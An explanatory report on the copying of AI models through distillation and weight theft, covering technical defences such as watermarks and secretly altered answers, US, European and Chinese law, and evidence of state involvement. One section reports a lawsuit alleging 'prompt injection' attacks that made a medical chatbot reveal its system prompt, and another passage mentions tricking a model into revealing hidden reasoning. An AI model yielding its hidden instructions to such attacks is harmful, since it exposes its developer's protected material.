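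The researchers used the honeypot to defend GPT-4.1 in medicine, finance and law. It reduced the student models' agreement with GPT-4.1 by 6.2% on average, and honest users got equally accurate answers. The method works mainly on copiers who choose each question based on the last reply, and would do much less against one who prepares all the questions in advance. The warning signs are also common among honest users, such as a medical student who spends an evening asking for explanations. A false alarm would do that student little harm, because the answers would still be correct, though with some odd digressions.

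### Watermarks in a student

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the teacher model's text. It doesn't stop anyone from training on that text, but the developer hopes to find traces of the pattern later in the student model.

For example, a secret key could mark half the possible tokens as favoured at each position, and the teacher could choose those slightly more often. Text from an unrelated model would contain favoured tokens about 50% of the time. If a student used them 52% of the time, a sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about 5,200 instead of 5,000. That is four standard deviations above the expected number, and a count that high would occur by chance in only about one in 30,000 samples.

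A reliable watermark would be valuable in the dispute over the Chinese models, because outsiders could test a published model for it without seeing Anthropic's account records. The methods Liu and colleagues tested in the October benchmark weren't reliable. They put three kinds of watermark into the teacher's answers, and the results varied with the copying method. One watermark often left no detectable signal, and another sometimes made a student trained on marked answers look less suspicious than one trained on unmarked answers. They also tried comparing the suspect model's replies with the teacher's, which needs no watermark, but this did not consistently rank real copies above unrelated models.

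These tests used only 1,000 requests, so a watermark might be easier to find in a student trained on millions of answers. Removing a watermark can also make the student less accurate. When the researchers translated the marked answers into French and back before training, one watermark's signal weakened, but the student's average accuracy fell from about 58% to 49%.

### Altering answers in secret

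The three agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make copying less useful. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that this advice covers requests that a developer is highly confident are malicious, and that the agencies want developers to alter the responses without telling the user.

Secrecy is useful because a copier whose account stops working knows at once and can open another, while one who gets slightly worse answers may keep paying for them and train a model on them.

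But a customer flagged by mistake wouldn't know either. In the earlier example, about 5,000 honest customers would get worse answers and wouldn't know to complain. A researcher might publish too low a score for the model, and a programmer might put faulty code into a product. If the developer had blocked them instead, they could at least have appealed or gone to a competitor.

One reply is that acting only on "high confidence" would exclude most of these people. If 99% of flagged accounts belonged to copiers, catching 475 copiers would affect only about five honest customers. A developer could also announce in its terms that it alters answers for suspected copiers, even if nobody knew when the policy applied to them. Or it could make only changes that leave the answer correct, but the paraphrasing in Jiang's tests did that and gave almost no protection.

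Copiers are also better placed than honest customers to notice altered answers. The agencies themselves warn that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. A small business that trusts its supplier probably has nothing similar. It is also unclear how well the alteration would work on a copier who missed it, because Jiang corrupted at most 30% of the answers, while a developer could alter every answer it sent to a flagged account.

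Secretly altering outputs is therefore hard to justify when the only evidence is a suspicious pattern of requests, since an open identity check does less harm if the suspicion is wrong. The case for altering outputs is stronger when payment records or other evidence tie an account to a company already known to be copying.

### What customers and students both need

Customers pay for good answers to their questions, and a student model trains on the same kind of questions and answers. None of these defences can therefore remove everything a student could learn from without also removing what the customer paid for. A developer can still withhold things that many customers don't need, such as raw reasoning, or make a thousand accounts hardly more useful than one. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that work on whole batches of answers could be more effective than those that change each answer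 separately.

Defences can still make copying slower and more expensive. If Alibaba had to collect ten times as much text to get the same benefit, the illustrative $3 million bill for the model's answers would become $30 million, plus the cost of more accounts and staff to manage them. That might deter a small company but probably not one of Alibaba's size. A developer would have to stop selling access to the model to prevent copying through the API completely.

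## What the law calls each act

A developer that lacks the technical means to stop copying can still go to court. US law has no specific offence of stealing a model, so companies and prosecutors have to use laws on hacking, trade secrets, copyright and contracts.

An intruder who copies a developer's weights has almost certainly committed serious federal crimes, whereas a customer who pays for answers and trains a competing model on them has broken a contract that a court might not enforce.

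### The federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison, and victims can also sue. An intruder who copies a weights file plainly breaks this law.

The CFAA is harder to apply to people who have some right to use the computer system. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own login to look up a number plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. His department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

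The Court held that people exceed their authorised access only when they get into parts of a computer, such as files or databases, that are off limits to them. It called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. Someone allowed to open folder Y but not folder X breaks the law by getting into X, but not by opening Y for a bad reason. The Court warned that the government's broader reading would make criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

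A company that trains a rival model on answers from its own account seems to be in much the same legal position as Van Buren. The developer gave it access and sent it the answers, which it then used for a forbidden purpose. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) conclude that since *Van Buren* nobody can base a CFAA claim only on a breach of a public website's terms. They add that using content one has paid to access doesn't violate the act either.

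Even if a court disagreed, the developer might recover little. The Court noted that the act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" focus on technological harm to data and systems, and losing customers to a competitor's model is a different kind of harm.

*Van Buren* also makes the CFAA less effective against insiders. An engineer who has permission to read the weights and copies them for a rival may not have violated the CFAA, though they have very probably stolen a trade secret. Using a colleague's login would be riskier, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has held that a former employee who used current employees' credentials acted without authorisation.

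xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, a former employee, may reflect this. It claims trade secret theft, fraud, breach of an employee agreement and a violation of California's computer-access law, but makes no claim under the CFAA.

### False names, closed accounts and stolen keys

Most of the companies accused in 2026 of copying American models didn't use ordinary accounts in their own names, so *Van Buren* doesn't settle their position. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract or policy can bar access or only a technical barrier can. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry site, suggests that contracts might limit access for insiders, including commercial partners, but that probably only technical barriers would limit it for outsiders. An API customer is between the two, as an outsider who has accepted a contract.

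*hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022) is the best-known later case. hiQ, a data analytics company, collected profiles LinkedIn's members had made public, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit upheld a temporary order that prevented LinkedIn from cutting hiQ off, reasoning that a page open to everyone has no barrier to access. But the court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions, and only about profiles anyone with a browser could see.

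An API does have a gate, because nobody can use it without a key. Under the rule in *hiQ*, as the National Law Review quotes it, people act without authorisation when they circumvent general access rules "such as username and password requirements". Using a stolen key is therefore the clearest case of access without authorisation, because the thief gets in with someone else's credentials, as with a stolen password. Lawfare points to another footnote in *Van Buren*, which mentions the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords "or similar information". That ban seems to apply to resellers of stolen API keys.

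The law is less clear on using a false name. In 2008 a jury convicted Lori Drew under the CFAA for setting up a fake MySpace account to bully a teenager. A judge overturned the verdict in 2009 because it "criminalizes what would be a breach of contract", according to Reason's *Supreme Court Places Limits on What Actions Violate Federal Hacking Law*. The Heritage Foundation's *High Court Got It Right in Van Buren v. U.S* likewise takes *Van Buren* to mean that people no longer risk prosecution for using a pseudonym on Facebook.

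But MySpace accepted anyone who signed up. A developer that checks customers' identities before issuing keys is trying to keep some people out, and a forged document gets round that check much as a stolen password gets round a login. The end of the hiQ case gives this view some support. In December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed that LinkedIn could establish CFAA liability based on contractors' use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. The agreement isn't a precedent, but hiQ's position was much weaker on the fake accounts than on the public profiles.

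Location rules raise the same problem. If the rule appears only in the terms, a customer in a banned country has probably only broken a contract. The developer has a stronger hacking claim if it has also blocked that company and told it to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA when it kept entering Facebook accounts after Facebook had sent it a warning letter and blocked its internet addresses, even though the accounts' users had given permission. If Anthropic closed Moonshot's accounts and told it in writing not to return, it would be easier to treat Moonshot's opening of any more false accounts as hacking.

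Prosecutors might do better with fraud law. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone who tells material lies to obtain money or property can be guilty of fraud even if the victim suffers no economic loss. A copier who paid full price under a false name could be guilty on this basis, but only if a model's answers count as property, which is uncertain. A case involving stolen credit cards is simpler, because using them is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers.

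### Weights and answers as trade secrets

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who acquires the secret by improper means, or who discloses or uses it without consent in certain circumstances. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy, and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery.

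Weights fit this definition well. They are valuable largely because competitors don't have them, and selling a model's answers doesn't disclose the weights. The law requires only reasonable precautions, so a developer wouldn't lose its claim just because it couldn't keep out a foreign intelligence agency. Anthropic's two-party approval and caps on outgoing data would count in its favour.

A model's answers fit trade secret law badly because the developer sends them to customers, who are generally free to publish them. Henderson and Lemley argue that a trade secret claim over material shared with the world would need an enforceable contract requiring secrecy. Copiers can also argue that they reverse engineered a product they bought by studying how it behaves.

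Misrepresentation is on the list of improper means, so a company that used false identities to get its accounts can't easily claim that it acquired the answers properly. But the developer still has to show that the company acquired a secret.

Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate for trade secret protection than answers, because OpenAI's efforts to stop them from leaking would help show that it took reasonable precautions. The operators who extracted such traces in 2026 could reply that they had only typed requests into a service that accepts them.

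Someone who uses parameter extraction to work out a model's hidden size or last layer obtains secret information, but does so by studying the model's outputs, a standard form of reverse engineering. The developer would then have to rely on the clause in its terms that forbids reverse engineering, and courts disagree about whether to enforce such clauses. The Fifth Circuit refused to apply a state law that made such a clause enforceable in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), while the Federal Circuit enforced one in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003).

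### Mass collection as improper means

The best precedent for a developer is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), from the Eleventh Circuit. Compulife's website let anyone get individual quotes for free from its database of life insurance premiums. The defendants had a hacker run a program that collected about 43 million quotes. The lower court thought taking them couldn't be improper because each quote was public. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed. It said that a collection too large for anyone to gather by hand could still be a trade secret, and that using a program to take it could be improper. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated Compulife's secret.

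A developer could make the same argument about 16 million exchanges with Claude, because no person could ask that many questions, even though any customer may ask one.

Copying a model through its API differs from the Compulife case in two important ways. Compulife's website was for people looking up a few quotes, while an API is meant for automated use, and a large honest business might send millions of requests. More importantly, the defendants in Compulife rebuilt part of a secret database that already existed. A model has no such database of answers. It writes new text for each question, so the copier ends up with a set of prompts and replies that the developer had never compiled.

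*Compulife* therefore fits parameter extraction better than distillation, because extraction recovers weights that the developer already has and keeps secret. The copier would still argue that carefully measuring a product's output is reverse engineering, however many measurements it takes.

### The lawsuits so far

A lawsuit between two medical AI companies seemed likely to test these questions. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which sells a chatbot that answers medical questions, sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get access, then used dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs written to make the chatbot reveal how it worked. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets*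 (2025) relied on trade secret law, the CFAA, copyright law's ban on getting around technical locks, contract law and unfair competition law.

The alleged secrets included the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave. The case was therefore about extracting something from a model that its owner had withheld, and would have been a better guide to stolen reasoning traces than to ordinary distillation. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) noted that the chatbot was free and open to the public, which weakened the case. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI*, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the suit in June, saying that its own app was older and that OpenEvidence had itself opened accounts with Pathway under false pretences.

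The court never ruled on the claims, because OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the suit without prejudice, so it can raise the claims again, and it planned to pursue them against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled a third, similar suit soon afterwards. Doximity asked a judge to dismiss the remaining case in September 2025, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). No later ruling on the merits has been found.

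Even a company whose employee took files can struggle to win a suit against the competitor that hired that employee. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI for the second time, this time without letting xAI amend its complaint. The judge found that asking new staff about past work isn't the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that handles such disputes, adds that xAI would next have had to prove that a particular stolen file or method had shaped something inside OpenAI's models.

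Copying would be much easier to prove with stolen weights, because an expert could compare the two files. With a student model trained on the API's outputs, the developer would have to rely on account records or unreliable watermarks.

There is no sign that any major developer had sued over distillation by December 2026, or that US prosecutors had charged anyone for it. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced no suit against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax when it accused them in February. Predictions about how courts would treat distillation therefore have to rely on cases about other things.

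### Theft for a foreign government

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes trade secret theft a crime. It has two offences, which differ mainly in what the thief intended or knew.

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intending or knowing that the act will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for it | Intending to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intending or knowing that this will harm the owner |
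| Longest prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Largest fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

The secret's value includes the research and other costs that the thief avoided. RAND gives the cost of training GPT-4 as $78 million. Counting only that, an organisation convicted of stealing the model's weights could face a fine of $234 million, three times the training cost.

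To use section 1831, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body tied to it, such as a company the government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. The thief's nationality doesn't decide which offence applies. If an engineer sold weights to a private Chinese company that wanted a better product, prosecutors could use section 1832, but they would need proof of that intent or knowledge to use section 1831. They can bring both charges over the same files, as they did against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

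Both offences also require a trade secret, or an attempt or conspiracy to steal one. If the answers a customer buys aren't secret, distilling a model from them isn't economic espionage, even if a government ordered it. A ministry that paid a company to collect a billion of Claude's answers might therefore not violate the act, but a freelance thief who copied the weights for money clearly would.

### Copyright in answers and weights

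Copyright would give a developer its strongest legal claim, because it applies to everyone, including people who never agreed to any terms. But US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a picture that its owner said a machine had made on its own.

The US Copyright Office has said that a prompt usually isn't enough to make the user an author either. If someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model chooses the rhymes and the words, so nobody owns the poem, though a person can own any parts they write or substantially rework. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers the companies' rights in the model's answers, but the companies probably have no rights to give.

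Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning. Training on someone else's text can infringe copyright if a person wrote it. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the Third Circuit has ruled against a defunct legal research start-up over its use of material from Westlaw, a legal database, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Claude's answers, unlike Westlaw's case summaries, are not written by a person.

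Weights may not qualify for copyright either. Henderson and Lemley point out that a training program sets the numbers automatically, and that copyright doesn't cover a method of operation. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also an unreadable file of numbers. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because a compiler translates a program that people wrote, while nobody writes weights in any form. They compare developers' choice of data and training methods to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. The argument is persuasive, but the courts have not settled the question.

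This hardly matters for the intruder, because hacking and trade secret law apply anyway, but it matters a great deal once stolen weights are public. Henderson and Lemley write that Meta at first used copyright notices to have copies of its Llama model removed from websites, but gave up as the model spread and people contested the notices. A trade secret claim also weakens as the secret becomes widely known. Someone who downloads leaked weights months later may therefore be free to use them, even though the person who leaked them could go to prison.

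### Whether copyright law overrides a contract

That leaves the training clause in the terms of service. A customer who opens an API account and accepts the terms has almost certainly made a contract. It is less clear whether a company can use a contract to restrict the copying of text that copyright doesn't protect.

State law governs contracts in the US, but federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Most courts look for an "extra element" that makes a claim different in kind from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit treated a buyer's agreement to the terms as enough to avoid preemption. It enforced a ban on commercial use of a database even though the buyer had never signed anything. Many courts have followed that decision.

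Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the songs, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. In 2022 the Second Circuit threw out its contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying and adaptation, which copyright law already governs.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), from a federal court in California, went further. Bright Data had collected public posts from X and sold them. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence. Judge William Alsup held that X's claims over this copying conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, even if they weren't equivalent to a copyright claim. He wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system". The claims would have let X stop others from copying posts it didn't own, denied them the right to fair use,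 and restricted material that Congress had left free.

A suit by OpenAI or Anthropic would probably depend on Ninth Circuit law, since both companies are in San Francisco and their terms choose California law. The outcome is hard to predict because Henderson and Lemley list the Ninth Circuit only as "perhaps" rejecting *ProCD*.

### Is the training clause a mirage?

Henderson and Lemley use these cases to argue that developers may not be able to enforce the training clause. Their first premise, the safest part of the argument, is that developers own no copyright in their models' answers. They say that a ban on using the answers to train a rival gives developers the same kind of control as a copyright, and call the Genius case "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation.

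That comparison is open to question. Google displayed the lyrics themselves, while a student model is trained on a teacher's answers and usually generates its own. American developers also argue, when authors sue them, that training on copyrighted text is fair use. If they are right, a ban on training does more than duplicate copyright, because copyright wouldn't have stopped the training. But this argument helps developers only against the reasoning in Genius, because Judge Alsup objected to contracts that take away fair use.

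His ruling may not apply to an API, however. He said he was dealing with standard terms that X imposed on hundreds of millions of users, not a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. Also, anyone could read the posts Bright Data collected, whereas a model's answers don't exist until a customer pays for them. A large company that negotiated its own agreement with Anthropic would have more trouble relying on the ruling than one that clicked through the standard terms.

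Henderson and Lemley also argue that courts are suspicious of agreements not to compete. They cite a case in which a court let an antitrust claim proceed against LinkedIn for allegedly giving better access to companies that promised not to compete with it. The wording of OpenAI's clause helps the developer here, because it doesn't stop a customer from building a rival model, only from using OpenAI's answers to do it. A judge could see that as an ordinary condition of sale, though a judge who worried about a few companies controlling AI might not.

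Henderson and Lemley make a stronger argument when they say that contracts bind only the people who make them, which usually excludes a company that trains on answers posted online or on a reseller's logs. The developer might sue whoever shared the answers, but that person may have little money and may not have broken any rule by sharing them. Damages would also be hard to calculate, even against a customer who clearly broke the contract.

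They also doubt that developers want to win such a case. AI companies train on text from websites whose terms may forbid it, so a strong ruling in favour of terms of service would help those websites sue them. The developers would not be sympathetic plaintiffs either. Lichtenberg points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That wouldn't excuse a customer who broke a contract, but it could affect how a judge approaches a question the law leaves open.

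"Mirage" is therefore too strong a word when a customer signed up under its own name, and Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms might be enforceable against people who agreed to them. They wrote in 2024, mainly about restrictions on use, before Anthropic described thousands of fraudulent accounts. A claim that a customer lied about its identity doesn't depend on copying, so copyright law is much less likely to override it. The developer might win that claim but recover little, since the customer may have paid for every answer.

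### Suing a company in China

A developer that sued a Chinese company in California would first have to show that the court had power over the company. Customers agree in the terms of service on where to settle disputes, but a company that used false names or a reseller can deny that it accepted those terms. China doesn't allow foreign plaintiffs to deliver court papers by post, so they have to go through a government office, which can take many months.

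The evidence of what happened to the answers would be on the company's computers, and Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. The developer would have to disclose enough of its account records to prove who was behind the traffic, and might reveal how it detects copying.

Collecting the money would also be difficult. China and the US have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, though Chinese courts have enforced some American ones. A company such as Alibaba, which does business in the US and is listed in New York, has more to lose from an American judgment than a start-up with no US assets.

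Prosecutors have a similar problem, since the US and China have no extradition treaty. They can charge people and wait for them to travel. According to Uren, Italy arrested Xu Zewei, an alleged Chinese state hacker, while he was on holiday in Milan, and extradited him to the US in 2026. An engineer accused only of distillation would have a good argument against extradition, because the act generally has to be a crime in both countries.

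### European and Chinese law

European law treats hacking similarly but is more favorable to contracts. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who enter a computer system without right by breaching a security measure. Its preamble says that breaking terms of service shouldn't by itself lead to criminal liability, which is close to the result of *Van Buren*. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive likewise lets people study and test a publicly available product.

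*Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) contrasts with *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. In *Ryanair*, the EU's highest court held that EU database law doesn't stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract. The lack of copyright in a model's answers might therefore weaken a training clause less in Europe than in California, although national contract law and competition law would still apply.

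China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law may fit the accusations of 2026 better than any American statute. Since October 2025 it has forbidden businesses to use fraud, coercion or ways around technical protections to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Using false identities looks like fraud, and tricking a model into revealing its encrypted reasoning looks like getting around a technical protection. A court would still have to decide whether answers that a model writes on request are data its developer "holds".

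Chinese courts have already protected a model under this law. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in a dispute over a model that turns photographs of people into comic-style drawings. The court found that the company behind a rival photo app, B612, had competed unfairly by using a model with largely the same structure and parameters. The ruling is more relevant to stolen weights than to distillation, because the company had used Douyin's parameters rather than training its own model on the drawings Douyin's model produced.

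An American developer could in theory sue DeepSeek or Moonshot in Beijing under the same law. It would have to prove who controlled the accounts and explain how the copying harmed its business in a market where it offers no service.

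## The Chinese state's part in copying and hacking

When US officials accuse China of stealing American AI, they could mean that Chinese spies took it, that a private Chinese company took it, or that the Chinese government knew what a company was doing and let it continue. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Degrees of state involvement

In *Beyond Attribution* (2012), Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, proposed a scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. He thought analysts put too much effort into identifying the machines used in an attack, which rarely works because the internet makes it easy to hide. Policymakers may care more about who is to blame for an attack than about who carried it out, so he suggested starting with the country it came from and asking how far that country's government was involved.

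His scale has ten steps. At the lowest, a government forbids the attack and helps stop it, and at the highest, its own forces attack together with outsiders. Four degrees cover most of the range in between.

| Degree | What the government does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows about the attack and chooses not to act | Warnings it received and then did nothing about |
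| Encouraged | Leaves the attack to others but approves of it or rewards it | Policies, money or praise tied to the attack itself |
| Directed | Orders or hires others to attack | Contracts, payments or messages that name targets |
| Carried out | Uses its own staff | The attackers' identities, workplace or chain of command |

A government that directs an attack also knows about it, but proof that it knew doesn't show that it gave any orders.

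Contractors can be hard to place on this scale. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains of a scanning platform built by a Chinese group that the FBI calls QTFY. *Dark models* (Lee 2026) says the group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the army and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. A contract with the ministry would be good evidence of direction, at least for the work it covers. But contractors also hack on their own initiative. US prosecutors said in 2025 that another Chinese contractor, i-Soon, attacked some victims at the request of government agencies and others without being asked, then tried to sell the agencies the data from the unrequested attacks. If a contractor stole a model's weights in the hope of selling them to the ministry, the ministry would have encouraged the theft by being a regular buyer,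 but not directed it.

Outsiders rarely see a contract between a state and attackers, so they usually infer the state's involvement from how the attackers behave. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) linked some ChatGPT accounts to the needs of Chinese intelligence partly because the users wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's chip industry. These signs show who would benefit from the stolen information, but not whether anyone in government asked for it.

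Skill used to be another clue that a state was behind an attack, since only a well-funded organisation could run a large and complicated operation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that this clue no longer works, because AI now lets one person run campaigns that needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A sophisticated attack on an AI developer would therefore be weaker evidence of state involvement than it would have been in 2024.

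### Known intrusions into AI developers

The best-known break-in at a leading AI developer has no known connection to a government. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story in The Star. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and so stole algorithmic insights, not weights.

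OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. In April 2023 they told employees about the break-in, but not the public or the FBI. The public attribution therefore rests on the company's own judgement, and there could be a link it didn't know about. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to its board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other countries from stealing its secrets. He was warning about what could happen, and the story doesn't suggest that China was behind this break-in.

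A 2024 attempt has a clearer connection to China. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a suspected China-based group that sent phishing emails to the company's employees. The group posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached malware, but OpenAI's defences stopped the emails before they reached employees' work accounts. The security company Proofpoint had reported in May 2024 that the same group was targeting fewer than ten people connected to one leading American AI organisation, probably to get unpublished information about generative AI.

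OpenAI relied on a source it called credible to identify the group that tried to phish its employees. The term "China-based" describes the attackers' location and doesn't identify their employer. The group was also phishing governments around the world, which is more typical of espionage than of ordinary crime. That makes state involvement plausible but doesn't show how deep it was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024) reports that China's government has repeatedly denied such accusations and called them smears.

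Chinese state hackers have broken into other large networks. In August 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners described a sustained campaign to gain long-term access to critical networks around the world. The hackers exploited flaws in routers and often avoided detection, particularly in telecommunications, transport, hotel and military networks. Lee adds that QTFY broke into US Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024.

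This is strong evidence of ability, but not of an attack on an AI developer, because CISA didn't name any among the targets. Success against a telephone company also doesn't guarantee success against Anthropic. CISA's first recommendation was to fix flaws hackers were already known to exploit, which suggests that many victims had neglected their equipment. An AI developer that keeps its software up to date would be harder to break into, though OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly still well short of the security they would need against a capable state.

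### The Linwei Ding case

The most thoroughly documented theft from a large AI company involved an employee. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he copied information from internal documents into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

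The stolen secrets covered the design of Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department didn't mention model weights. The documents would have helped someone build the machines that train models, which takes far more money and time than running a stolen model.

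Ding was working with two Chinese companies while still at Google. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names them as Rongshu, which offered him the job of chief technology officer, and Zhisuan, which he founded. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China's computing infrastructure match the international level. The Justice Department said he also intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

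In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". In August, Judge Vince Chhabria left the theft convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his thefts would benefit that government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

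Prosecutors based the theft charges on what Ding did up to April 2023, but their best evidence of his plans to work with state bodies came from that September and October. The judge said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in the autumn. Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after the plans existed, but the judge said prosecutors hadn't presented this to the jury as a theft. Prosecutors replied that the earlier uploads and the download were parts of one continuing crime.

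On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing the theft convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

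Even if the department wins, the case will reveal little about what the Chinese state did. Judge Chhabria ruled earlier that the statute doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft (Courthouse News). A person can intend to help a government that doesn't know about them. On Healey's scale, prosecutors would still have to show that an official knew Ding was stealing. The talent programme shows that Shanghai encouraged engineers to bring their expertise to China, which is legal, but not that it encouraged them to bring stolen files.

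In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme called MiraclePlus that had invested in it, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said China's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One case could not prove or disprove so broad a claim. Ding took real secrets, but there is no public evidence that any successful Chinese model depended on them.

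### Thefts nobody has reported

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading AI model. The known intrusions reached messages, inboxes or hardware designs. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND counted have no publicly known link to a state.

That may only mean that the public hasn't found out. The owner might not notice the theft, or might notice and keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the 2023 break-in. QTFY operated for eight years, from May 2018 to June 2026, before the US seized its platform. A spy agency could also use a stolen model without ever showing it to outsiders.

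All this makes the lack of reports weak evidence that nothing has happened. A little probability theory shows how weak. Let h be someone's estimate, before considering the silence, that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. Let d be the chance that the public would know by now if it had. If nobody has reported a theft, and any report would have been true, the estimate becomes:

P(theft, given no report) = h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

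| Estimate before considering the silence | If the public would know 10% of the time | If 50% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

If most such thefts stay secret, the lack of public reports gives little reason to lower an estimate of the chance that the Chinese state has the weights, whether that estimate started at 50% or 5%. It also gives no reason to raise it. People who say that a perfect theft would leave no trace have explained why they don't lower their estimate, but not how they arrived at it. The same argument would support a belief that Russia, Israel or a criminal gang has the weights.

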